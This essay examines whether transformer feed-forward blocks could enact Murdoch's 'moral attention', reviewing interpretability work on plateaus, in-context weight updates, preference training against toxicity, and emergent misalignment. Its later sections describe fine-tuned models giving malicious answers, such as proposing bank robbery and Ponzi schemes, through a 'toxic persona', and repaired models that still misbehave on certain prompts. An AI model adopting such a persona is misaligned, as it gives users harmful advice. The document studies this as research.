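Bombaerts and colleagues make many of these reservations themselves. They present the comparison as functional, meaning that a model and a person may do similar jobs without being similar kinds of thing. They write that a model's attention has nothing to do with consciousness and that its training involves no understanding. This makes "enacts" a surprisingly strong word, since playing a role similar to moral attention is not the same as carrying it out.

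They also call their contribution theoretical and report no experiments. They worry that reducing loving attention to vector arithmetic could turn a moral practice into "mere stylistic preference adjustment", and they propose testing whether their vectors produce real moral sensitivity or only change the wording. They doubt that a system without consciousness and lived experience could straightforwardly replicate the personal transformation Murdoch describes. Elsewhere they are less cautious, writing that their exploration "demonstrates the feasibility" of building moral reasoning into a model's basic components, but without experiments it shows at most that people could try to do this.

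In *From Morality Installation in LLMs to LLMs in Morality-as-a-System* (March 2026), Bombaerts criticises the assumption that developers can install morality in a model during training and expect it to stay there. Bombaerts argues that moral behaviour emerges from seven interacting components: the network itself, its training data, the training that aligns it with human values, a company's instructions to it, content moderation, what happens while the system is running, and the user interface. Feed-forward blocks appear only as part of the network, alongside the vector space and the attention mechanism.

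The essay also has no experiments, but it offers hypotheses that researchers could turn into tests. One is that the directions a model uses to represent moral concepts drift during later training before its answers become noticeably worse. To test this, researchers could measure a direction for harm when a company releases a model and again after each update, then check whether a falling cosine between the original and updated directions predicts later failures. Bombaerts treats the existence of such directions as a working hypothesis and cites the 2025 paper when noting that their stability is still an open question.

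The essay does not discuss Murdoch, and its idea of morality is quite different from hers. Following Luhmann, Bombaerts describes morality as a form of communication in which people give or withhold esteem. Murdoch, by contrast, designed her example so that M's change of heart need never show in anything M says or does.

Bombaerts does not withdraw the earlier proposal and still regards training methods as a necessary part of the larger system. But the new position makes the claim about the feed-forward block harder to defend. If a deployed model "is not itself the moral system", as Bombaerts now writes, then one type of component inside the model can contribute to moral behaviour but can hardly enact moral attention by itself.

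## Whether running the model reshapes a perception

For a feed-forward block to enact moral attention, a change in its features must also change what the model perceives. During a forward pass, only the vector passing through the model can change. Whether that counts as a "reshaping of perception" depends on what we mean by reshaping.

A block might re-describe its input by changing how much the vector at one position reflects each word of the text. It might sort inputs into categories, so that differences within a category shrink. Or it might help the model represent the same thing under a new concept, as in Murdoch's example of a mother-in-law, M, who comes to see her daughter-in-law, D, as spontaneous instead of undignified. Experiments show that blocks re-describe their inputs and do some sorting, but only the change of concept resembles what Murdoch meant.

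### Changing the mix of words

Attention has already combined contributions from several words in the vector that a feed-forward block reads, and the block can change their proportions. Suppose "river" has contributed (2, 0) to a vector and "bank" has contributed (0, 1). A neuron with key (0, 1), no bias and value (0, 3) fires with strength 1, entirely because of "bank", and writes (0, 3). Adding this to the residual stream gives (2, 4), of which (2, 0) comes from "river" and (0, 4) from "bank", so the contribution from "bank" is now the larger of the two.

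Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how much feed-forward blocks change each word's contribution to the vector at each position. They studied BERT, GPT-2 and similar models, which are small and old by current standards. They estimated the contributions before and after each block and calculated one minus the rank correlation between the two sets, so a score of 0 means the block left the ranking unchanged. The average over layers was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Layer normalisation scored higher, at 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2.

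The blocks mostly strengthened links between pieces that belong together, such as "stud" and "ies" or "soap" and "opera". Across all pairs of words in BERT, the strengthening correlated only weakly with how often the words occur together (0.06 to 0.14), although the pairs strengthened most include some common phrases.

Later steps cancel much of this effect. The model adds the block's output to a stream vector that is more than twice as long in most layers, so the old mixture dominates the sum. The block's effect on the mixture also depends on a few unusually large numbers in its output, which the next normalisation step tends to shrink. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions that normalisation shrinks most, the block's score fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. In GPT-2 this normalisation affects only the input to the next attention step, so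 the block's full contribution stays in the stream, where later parts of the model could still use it.

Even without the cancellation, this would be a weak kind of reshaping. Joining "soap" to "opera" gives a model a better description of the text, but any model that handles phrases has to do this, whatever the text is about.

### Sorting inputs into categories

There is better evidence that feed-forward blocks sort their inputs. Using GPT-2 Large, researchers took two texts that differ only in their last word, "The house was big" and "The house was in", and recorded the model's vector at that word in an early layer. They then blended the two vectors in small steps, from all "big" to all "in". They put each blend back into the model and measured how far the output had moved from the "big" output towards the "in" output.

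For some pairs of texts, the output changed steadily. For others, it hardly changed at first, then switched over within a few steps and hardly changed again. The flat stretches are known as activation plateaus. They became flatter, and the jump between them sharper, with more layers between the blending and the measurement.

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the experiment with either attention or the feed-forward blocks frozen in every layer, replacing each frozen component's output with its average over all the blends. Freezing attention barely changed the curves, while freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely. The feed-forward blocks were also most sensitive to small changes in their input at the point in the blend where the output jumped.

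Three neurons are enough to show how a block can do this. Let t be the position in the blend, from 0 to 1. The stream carries t, and the block adds:

block(t) = −ReLU(t) + 5 × ReLU(t − 0.4) − 5 × ReLU(t − 0.6)

| Blend t | Block adds | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The block removes the difference of 0.2 between the blends 0.1 and 0.3 and increases the difference between 0.3 and 0.7 from 0.4 to 1. The first neuron flattens the curve by writing against its own key, as most neurons did in the earlier experiments on keys and values. Such neurons might therefore help produce plateaus in real models, but the plateau experiments did not measure this.

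The freezing result comes from example pairs in a single model released in 2019, but plateaus are more widespread. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes them as regions where small changes to the stream hardly affect the output. Models with random weights lack these regions, which emerge during training and develop sharper boundaries as training continues or models get larger. A path between two texts typically crosses only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neuron gates change sign along the way. Dissimilar texts fall into different regions, which suggests that the regions follow differences in meaning.

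*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found plateaus in six newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and suggests a different purpose for them. A model that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them while keeping the features, and the plateaus may do this. If so, the model should react more readily to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

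They tested this by turning the stream's vector in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the output near the top of the model changed by a set amount. Some directions came from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". If u and v are the amounts of push along two directions, each measured against the push that breaks the plateau on its own, the boundary of the plateau roughly follows this equation:

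uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the total length of the push matters, so an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same length as a single direction. The researchers measured p at about 2.3 for directions taken from sentence pairs and about 2 for random ones. At p = 2.3, an even mixture breaks the plateau at u = v = 0.74, a total length of 1.05, which is about 5% longer than for a single direction. The effect is small, but it appeared in all six models.

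On this account, the differences that disappear on a plateau are mostly noise. The blended vectors in these experiments are also artificial, and ordinary text might never produce them. So a plateau around a description of D would not show that the model ignores real differences between D and other people. To show that, researchers would need to vary what the text describes.

### The comparison with human perception

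Psychologists call this kind of sorting in people categorical perception. The standard example is speech. The sounds /b/ and /p/ differ mainly in the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of the voice, which can vary continuously. If perception is categorical, two sounds whose delays differ by 10 milliseconds are hard to tell apart when both are heard as /b/ and easier when one is heard as /b/ and the other as /p/.

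Human listeners fit this picture less well than psychologists once thought. In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) argues that the classic results are an artefact of the tasks and that people encode speech sounds largely continuously. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment in which people heard a word between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on a picture. Even when they correctly chose the beach, they looked at the peach more often if the delay was 10 milliseconds than if it was 0, so they had kept detail about the sound after categorising it. A model whose output barely changes across a plateau would be less like a human listener in this respect than it first appears.

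*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) varies the text itself instead of blending vectors, which is closer to the human experiments. Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences and measured the distances between the resulting vectors in six models. In all six, numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than their sizes alone would predict. Crossing the boundary accounted for 5 to 27% of the variation in distance, beyond what their sizes explained. This effect did not appear around 15, where the number of digits stays the same.

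The study found no jump between cold and hot temperatures, which matters more for the claim about perception because "hot" and "cold" are categories of meaning, like "vulgar" and "spontaneous", while the boundary at 10 depends on how we write numbers. A jump may have been harder to find because the boundary between hot and cold is vague. Still, the only clear sorting in this study was at 10, where it follows the written form of the numbers.

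Of the five models trained to follow instructions, only two could reliably sort the numbers by digit count when asked, although the other three also had the boundary in their vectors. In one Llama model, the boundary was much clearer at layer 16 than at layer 5, but pushing the vectors along the direction separating the two groups changed the model's confidence in comparing numbers by only 0.02 at layer 16, compared with 0.62 at layer 5. Cacioli measured the residual stream, so these results do not show which part of the model produces the boundary.

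Sorting is in any case a poor match for moral attention. In her first view of D, M has already classed her as vulgar and stopped noticing what else might be true of her. Looking again means recovering the details M missed as a result. A block that only removed differences within a category would make those details harder to recover.

### Context as an implicit change of weights

People can hear the same sound as one category or another depending on the speech around it. According to *Nonlinear dynamics in auditory cortical activity reveal the neural basis*, the effect is stronger when the sound is ambiguous. A comparable effect in a language model would be an earlier sentence changing how the model represents a passage whose words stay the same. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can describe any such effect of context on a block as a change to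 the block's weights.

The idea is that 2 × 6 and 4 × 3 give the same result, so we can account for the same product by changing either factor. Let z be the vector that a block reads at some position without the extra context, and z′ the vector it reads with the context. A neuron's score, leaving aside its bias, is key · z in one case and key · z′ in the other. We look for a new key that gives the context's score on the old vector:

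new key · z = key · z′

Try adding some multiple c of z to the key. Then (key + c × z) · z = key · z + c × (z · z), and this equals key · z′ if

c = key · (z′ − z) / (z · z)

So every neuron's key changes by a multiple of the same vector z. If W is the matrix whose rows are the keys, the changes together form one matrix:

change in W = W(z′ − z)zᵀ / (z · z)

This change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change to the keys that reproduces the context's effect. In the toy block from the first section, suppose the input is (2, 1) without the context and (2, 3) with it.

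| Neuron | Key | Key · (2, 3) | New key | New key · (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3 | (0.8, 1.4) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 5 | (1.8, 1.4) | 5 |

The third and fifth columns agree, so the block writes the same thing in both cases, which is (0, 1) once we include the biases and values. But the context also changed the stream from (2, 1) to (2, 3), and this change bypasses the block. To match the layer's full output, we also have to add the missing (0, 2), for example as a constant at the end of the block.

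The real keys never change. The model does only the calculation that uses the context and the old keys. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because no hardware computes it, and they compare it to a counterfactual, a statement about what weights would have had the same effect. The update also differs between positions. Suppose another position has the vector (1, 2), and the context again adds (0, 2), making (1, 4). Neuron 2 should score 4, but the new key (0.8, 1.4) gives only 3.6 on (1, 2), so this position would need a different update.

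The identity holds for current models too. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to every position and every layer. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend it to gated blocks such as those in Llama and Gemma, where both sets of reading vectors change. They asked a small Gemma model for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot, then replaced the prompt with weight changes that they recalculated for every new token. At full numerical precision, the model chose the same tokens as it had with the prompt. The method also worked when the context included an image.

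We can use this identity to say that the context has reshaped the block, but the identity is too general to support any claim about moral attention. It holds for any prompt, including the robot's forecast, and for random weights. It also holds if we replace attention with another way of bringing in context. Like the theorem that rewrites any block as a memory of examples, it redescribes what the model does without showing what the model has learned. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence does not mean that the model runs such a learning algorithm, and they note that infinitely many other updates would give the same output.

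Dherin and colleagues offer some experimental evidence in addition to the algebra. In small transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from real training on those examples, and reduced the error in a similar way. So the implicit change can resemble learning when a prompt contains a task with right answers. Extending that conclusion to a prompt about a daughter-in-law would be a considerable step.

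### "Let me look again" in a prompt

Suppose we give a language model the same description of D twice: "D came to lunch in a bright dress, talked over everyone and laughed loudly at her own jokes." The description follows "Let me look again" in one version and "Let me sit down" in the other. The second phrase is a control of about the same length, so that any difference in the results comes from what the words mean. The phrases have to come before the description because each position in these models can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

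Each word of the description starts with the same vector in both versions, so attention has to bring in the difference by adding information from "look again" to the vector at "laughed". The feed-forward block can then respond to the combination.

Suppose the first number in the stream stands for someone reconsidering a judgement and the second for loud laughter. The vector at "laughed" is (0, 2) after the control phrase and (1, 2) after "look again". A neuron with key (1, 1) and a bias of −2 scores 0 on the first vector and 1 on the second, so it fires only after "look again". It scores −1 on the phrase alone, (1, 0), and does not fire. If the neuron's value raises the score of "spontaneous", the block has applied a new concept to the same behaviour, and only where the text describes that behaviour. A fixed "loving attention vector" cannot do this on its own, because it shifts everyone by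 the same amount.

The rank-one identity also lets us describe the neuron's key as having changed from (1, 1) to (1, 1.5), as if the neuron had become more sensitive to laughter. That sounds a little like M starting to notice something in D that she had dismissed. But the key in the weights is still (1, 1), so the neuron will behave as before on a text without the phrase.

Kinder adjectives would not be enough to show that a real model's view of D had changed. Stories in which a character says "let me look again" often continue with a kinder judgement, so a model trained to predict text could learn to supply kinder words after that phrase. It might also represent M as about to change her mind, while representing D exactly as before. To distinguish these possibilities from a changed view of D, we should ask the model for something other than M's description of D. For example, we could ask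 how likely D is to sit with a sick neighbour, or what a waiter who had never met M would think of D.

We also need a second person whom the text shows to be unkind, such as a guest, E, who mocks the waiter's stammer. A fair second look should help D more than E.

| What we measure after "look again" | Only the wording changed | The model became kinder to everyone | The model's view of D changed |
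|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for D | Kinder | Kinder | Kinder |
| Predictions about D's conduct | Same | More favourable | More favourable |
| Predictions about E's conduct | Same | More favourable | About the same |

We can put the comparison between D and E into one number:

selectivity = (change in prediction for D) − (change in prediction for E)

If the phrase raises the probability that D helps the neighbour from 50% to 65%, and the probability that E does from 20% to 21%, the selectivity is 14 percentage points. If the probability for E also rises by 15 points, the selectivity is zero, and the phrase has only made the model more likely to predict help in general.

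Even if selectivity were high, the feed-forward blocks might not be responsible, because attention in later layers could also combine the phrase with the description. Researchers could test this with the freezing method from the plateau experiments, running the "look again" version while holding the blocks' outputs at the words describing D to their values from the control version. If the predictions about D returned to their old level and unrelated answers stayed the same, the change would depend on the blocks. They would need to freeze the outputs at the description rather than at the last word before the answer, where the blocks may simply be preparing the word "spontaneous".

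Good results on all these tests would be real evidence that a block helps a model represent the same person under a new concept. They would cover only part of Murdoch's example, because M looks again as a result of her own self-criticism, while in these tests the writer of the prompt supplies the phrase. A model can also produce such a phrase itself while reasoning, and attention would then carry it to later positions in the same way. But the model would need to return to the description at those positions, for instance by restating it, because the vectors at the original words cannot change once the model has moved past them.

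### Whether reading a description is perceiving

One could object that none of this concerns perception, because a language model receives text. When M looks at D again, she may notice a gesture that nobody has described, or find that her first impression was wrong. A model can only reread words that someone has already chosen. If M wrote the description while she was jealous, her jealousy has shaped all the model's evidence. The model could come to treat the description as unreliable, but it could not check it against D.

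A functionalist would reply that a state counts as a perception because of what it does, whatever the system is made of. It must take in information about something, guide what the system does next and be capable of being mistaken. Beckmann and Queloz discuss similar conditions for saying that a model represents something. The internal state must play the causal role described earlier, and there must be a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly. On one theory they discuss, training provides this difference by selecting internal states for what they do, so a state selected for tracking bridges is in error when it responds to something else.

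This reply suits Bombaerts and colleagues, who make a functional comparison. Murdoch's example also helps them because it uses "perception" loosely. The objection is weaker for models that take images as input, because their feed-forward neurons can respond to what an image shows.

However, the reply does not fully support the claim. Beliefs also carry information, guide behaviour and can be mistaken, so these conditions do not distinguish perceiving someone from having an opinion about them. One difference is that perception normally changes as its object changes. If D puts down her glass, M's view of her changes at once, but the model's representation stays the same until someone adds a sentence. A model connected to a live camera would meet this condition much better than one that reads a story.

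The functionalist reply also makes it harder to attribute the perception to the feed-forward block in particular. If perceiving D means taking in information about her and using it, the block does only one step of the process. Attention gathers the information, the residual stream carries it, and later layers turn it into an answer.

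## Whether training reshapes what the blocks do

Bombaerts and colleagues make their claim about the feed-forward block while discussing learning, so experiments on training are the fairest test of it. Training can change a neuron's key, which alters what the neuron detects, or its value, which alters what it writes. It can also change only the vectors that reach the neuron, so that the neuron fires on different occasions. A new view of people would require the model to represent the same text differently, but the model's answers can also change just because what it writes has changed.

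### Training against toxic language

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used a common version, direct preference optimisation, to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. This model has 24 feed-forward blocks with 4,096 neurons each.

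They first trained a probe that recognised toxic online comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these values promoted swear words or insults such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting just one of these values from the final stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1, for prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

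Preference training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Their keys and values, like every other part of the model, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. The neurons fired less because the residual stream reaching them had changed. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and a bias of −1. When the stream is (2, 1), the neuron's input is 2 − 1 = 1, so it fires. If earlier blocks move the stream to (0.9, 1), the input is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and with ReLU the neuron writes nothing.

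Lee and colleagues traced this movement to tiny changes in the values of many neurons in earlier blocks. Most of these neurons are nearly inactive, and GPT-2's activation function gives them a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a value changes by (0.01, 0) and its neuron's activation is −0.1, the stream moves by (−0.001, 0). Together, 1,100 such neurons would move the stream from (2, 1) to (0.9, 1).

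The toxic neurons could still make the model's output toxic. When the researchers multiplied the keys of seven of them by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. In the toy example, the same change raises the neuron's score from −0.1 to 8.

This looks like a redirected response. The trained GPT-2 resembles M, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, before she looks again at D, because it behaves well while what produced the insults is still in place. The stream has also changed, so the later blocks do receive a different representation of the text, which could count against this view. But Lee and colleagues found that the stream moved in much the same direction for different prompts, which suggests a general push away from toxic words more than a change in how the model interprets each text.

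### Small changes in most neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later disputed how much the toxic neurons matter. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, they repeated the training on four models. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 neurons with the most toxic values to their average activations after training. If lower activation of the toxic neurons explained the improvement, this change should have reproduced most of it, but it reproduced between 2.5 and 24%.

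The rest came from small shifts in activation throughout the feed-forward blocks. After training, 52 to 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by whether their values pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. The table shows average toxicity after each change.

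| Model | Original | After preference training | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed | Edit based on ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.162 |

Changing all four groups reduces toxicity about as much as the training did. This is less surprising given that the groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction and none that moved the other way. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a few toxic neurons account for the change. Lee and colleagues showed that amplifying seven keys can bring toxicity back, but those neurons may have played only a small part in removing it.

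The last column matters most for the comparison with Murdoch. Yang and colleagues calculated a direction from the vectors of five swear words or insults and five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "peace". They then raised or lowered the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, depending on how each neuron's value lined up with that direction. This did nearly as well as preference training in two models and better in the other two, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals slightly less well. If ten words are enough to reproduce the improvement, much of it probably consists of avoiding certain vocabulary. Murdoch rejects such a mere swap of words as an account of M.

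Both studies suggest that preference training makes small, widely spread changes because it penalises large departures from the original model. Other kinds of training have no such penalty, and their effects on the blocks can be more concentrated.

### Adding one direction to a block

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, sometimes changes how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with a rank-one change in a single layer.

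A rank-one change to a block's output matrix adds multiples of one vector to the values of all its neurons. For example, the added vector could be (0, −1) in the toy block from the first section.

| Neuron | Old value | Multiple | Added | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) | (3, −0.5) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 2 | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |

On the input (2, 1), neurons 1 and 3 fire with strength 1, and the block's output changes by (0, −3), from (−1, 1) to (−1, −2). On the input (2, 3), the three activations are 1, 1 and 3, and the output changes by (0, −7.5), from (0, 1) to (0, −6.5). The change always lies along the same line, and the block's activations determine its size.

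The output matrix of one block in Muse Glimmer, the Meta model described earlier, has about 133 million entries, but specifying such a rank-one change to it takes only 26,624 numbers, a multiple for each neuron and one number for each entry of the added vector. The fact-editing method ROME also makes a rank-one change, but it calculates the multiples to disturb other facts as little as possible. In fine-tuning, gradient descent finds the multiples, and nothing keeps the effect narrow.

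Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, used the recipe that Turner and colleagues released to train the open model Qwen2.5-14B, allowing only a rank-one change to the output matrix of the feed-forward block in layer 24. The training data were 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chats. Averaged over three runs, 28.5% of the trained model's coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the original model.

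Given the same text, every neuron in that block fires exactly as it did before the training, because nothing earlier in the model has changed. The block still detects the same things, but its output is different. Only the later layers, whose neurons receive the altered stream, can represent the text in a new way.

The block's contribution may also depend little on the subject of the text. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined similar small changes trained for other tasks and found that what they added to the model's vectors lay almost along a single line, whether the text was a training example or an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. This is close to the "loving attention vector" that Bombaerts and colleagues proposed, except that here the strength and sign can vary with the input.

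### How far the effect spreads

Training a model on wrong answers in one subject can cause bad behaviour in many others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on any one field produced malicious or unethical answers across 44 test prompts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

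These models still behave normally much of the time. In Epifano's experiment, about seven in ten coherent answers were not misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears in different model families and sizes, but researchers disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

A small change to a model's weights may have wider effects than a large one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, allowing changes to all the attention and feed-forward matrices but limiting their rank. A rank-one change can add one direction to each matrix's output, and a rank-64 change can add 64.

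| Rank of the change | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Answers containing insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

When they let every weight change, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. They suggest that a model with little room to change cannot learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, so it relies on a general disposition to cause harm, which makes such code somewhat more likely, and that a model with more room can learn the skill without that disposition. The table comes from one run per rank, and smaller models in the same family did not show the pattern. Training on bad medical advice also gave a different result, with about 22% of answers misaligned even when every weight could change.

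A change in one feed-forward block is enough to cause emergent misalignment, but attention also contributes. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three small models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, allowing both attention and the feed-forward blocks to change. They then replaced the outputs of five attention heads in each model with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads had much less effect. The heads may partly pass on the output of altered blocks, since training had changed the heads' inputs too.

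### A character from the training text

A likely reason for the breadth is that the model already represents villains. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o and used it to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding its direction to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad answers. Some reasoning models that they had rewarded for wrong answers described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

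In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents from a training collection for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, by contrast, identifies a feature for the model's usual helpful manner that weakens in misaligned models. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1%.

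Two other results also fit this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a set of questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights before harmful fine-tuning reduced the later misalignment, often even when the researchers had found those weights using a different subject from that of the fine-tuning.

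But the persona explains only part of the misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt removed their version of the direction from a misaligned model, the share of its answers that were misaligned fell only by about half, from 21% to 10%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a rank-one change but found that no change in the added weights reliably accompanied the onset of misalignment. The persona studies also measured activations between or after the model's components, so they don't establish that feed-forward blocks produce the persona in ordinary use.

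A stronger villain feature mainly affects the character in whose voice the model answers, while in Murdoch's example M changes how she sees D. The two changes are related, because M saw D unfairly partly out of snobbery and jealousy, and a less jealous M would probably have seen her more fairly. A model that answers in a villain's voice might likewise represent a user's illness as an opportunity instead of a misfortune, or it might represent the illness as it always did and give worse advice. These experiments graded answers, so they don't show which of these happens.

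### When only attention changes

Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses a block without changing the block itself. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (May 2026) analyses prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model has to work out from the two examples that the question is about nationality, then retrieve the answer. The researchers trained only part of the attention step, leaving their constructed block of facts, described earlier, unchanged.

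They proved that attention learns to weight the two words within an example equally but the two examples differently. This helps because the block has neurons that add the weights of a matching subject and answer and square the sum. Leaving aside the weight on Curie, suppose Einstein and Germany each get 0.4, and Newton and England each get 0.1. The correct relation scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A relation with the countries swapped scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the model can distinguish them. With equal weights of 0.25, both would score 0.50.

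In the experiments, eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. The same attention pattern appeared when the block had learned its facts in earlier training instead of having them built in. A model can therefore learn to use existing knowledge in a new way with very little training and no change to its blocks. The study doesn't show that blocks stay the same in ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers kept them fixed in the main analysis.

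Of these changes, this one is the most like M's decision to look again, because the model draws on the same text in different proportions. But it happens in the attention part of the layer, so attention would be a better candidate than the feed-forward block for a mechanical counterpart to a second look.

### Murdoch's conditions after training

The table applies the five conditions from Murdoch's example to three kinds of training. In one of these, Epifano repaired the misaligned models by training them further on corrected medical answers.

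| Condition | Against toxic language | On bad medical advice | On corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object | Yes, the same prompts | Yes, the same questions | Yes, the same questions |
| Inward change | Yes, small shifts in most neurons | Yes, one direction added to one block | Yes, in the direction added earlier |
| Self-criticism | No | No | No |
| New concepts | Little sign of any | Probably an existing persona, made stronger | Not measured |
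| Better fit to the person | Not tested | No | Medical advice improved, but nobody tested views of people |

The first two conditions are easy to meet, since almost any training changes a model's internals while the test questions stay the same. The condition about concepts is harder to judge. The persona's existence before fine-tuning doesn't count against a model, because M also knew the word "spontaneous" before she applied it to D. We would need to know whether the model applies a different concept to the same person, and none of these experiments measured that.

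### The case for the analogy

Bombaerts and colleagues could reasonably take encouragement from emergent misalignment. Training a model on bad medical advice, through a rank-one change in one block, altered what it wrote about money, power and other people. If training only taught particular replies, it should have affected medical answers and little else. Murdoch thought that a person's way of seeing affects their conduct in many situations at once, and the wide effects of this small change are at least consistent with that idea.

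Wang and colleagues also found that they could sometimes use the toxic persona feature to detect that a training procedure was producing misalignment before it showed up in their tests of the model's answers. This early internal change is a modest parallel to M's unseen change of view.

Improvements also spread beyond the training topic. Epifano trained the misaligned models for another 107 steps on 1,712 corrected medical answers, and misaligned answers to the unrelated questions fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions lowered the rate to 2.5%, while the same amount of ordinary chat lowered it only to 14.9%.

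Such repairs may be less effective than they seem. Rao and colleagues first saw misaligned models recover after only 40 good examples, but then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Epifano's corrections were close in length to the originals, so they are less likely to have this problem. But Dubiński and colleagues, cited by Epifano, found that a repaired model can pass the usual questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. Such a model would again resemble the early M, who was usually polite but had not changed her opinion.

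Researchers could test the analogy more directly by training a model on the pairs of dismissive and generous responses that Bombaerts and colleagues suggest. They could then repeat the previous section's comparison of D with the unkind guest E to see whether the model had become fairer or merely kinder. Putting the original feed-forward blocks back into the trained model would show whether any improvement depended on changes to those blocks.

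### The case against it

The main objection is that an external loss drives all these changes and would drive the opposite changes equally well. In the toy block, replacing the added vector (0, −1) with (0, 1) gives a change of the same size with the opposite effect. Gradient descent fits whichever examples the developers supply, so the same method can give a model the manner of a villain or a saint, and nothing in the arithmetic distinguishes moral progress from corruption. The case of Katsafanas's man, who drifts into misogyny by reading websites, is closer to this process than M's is.

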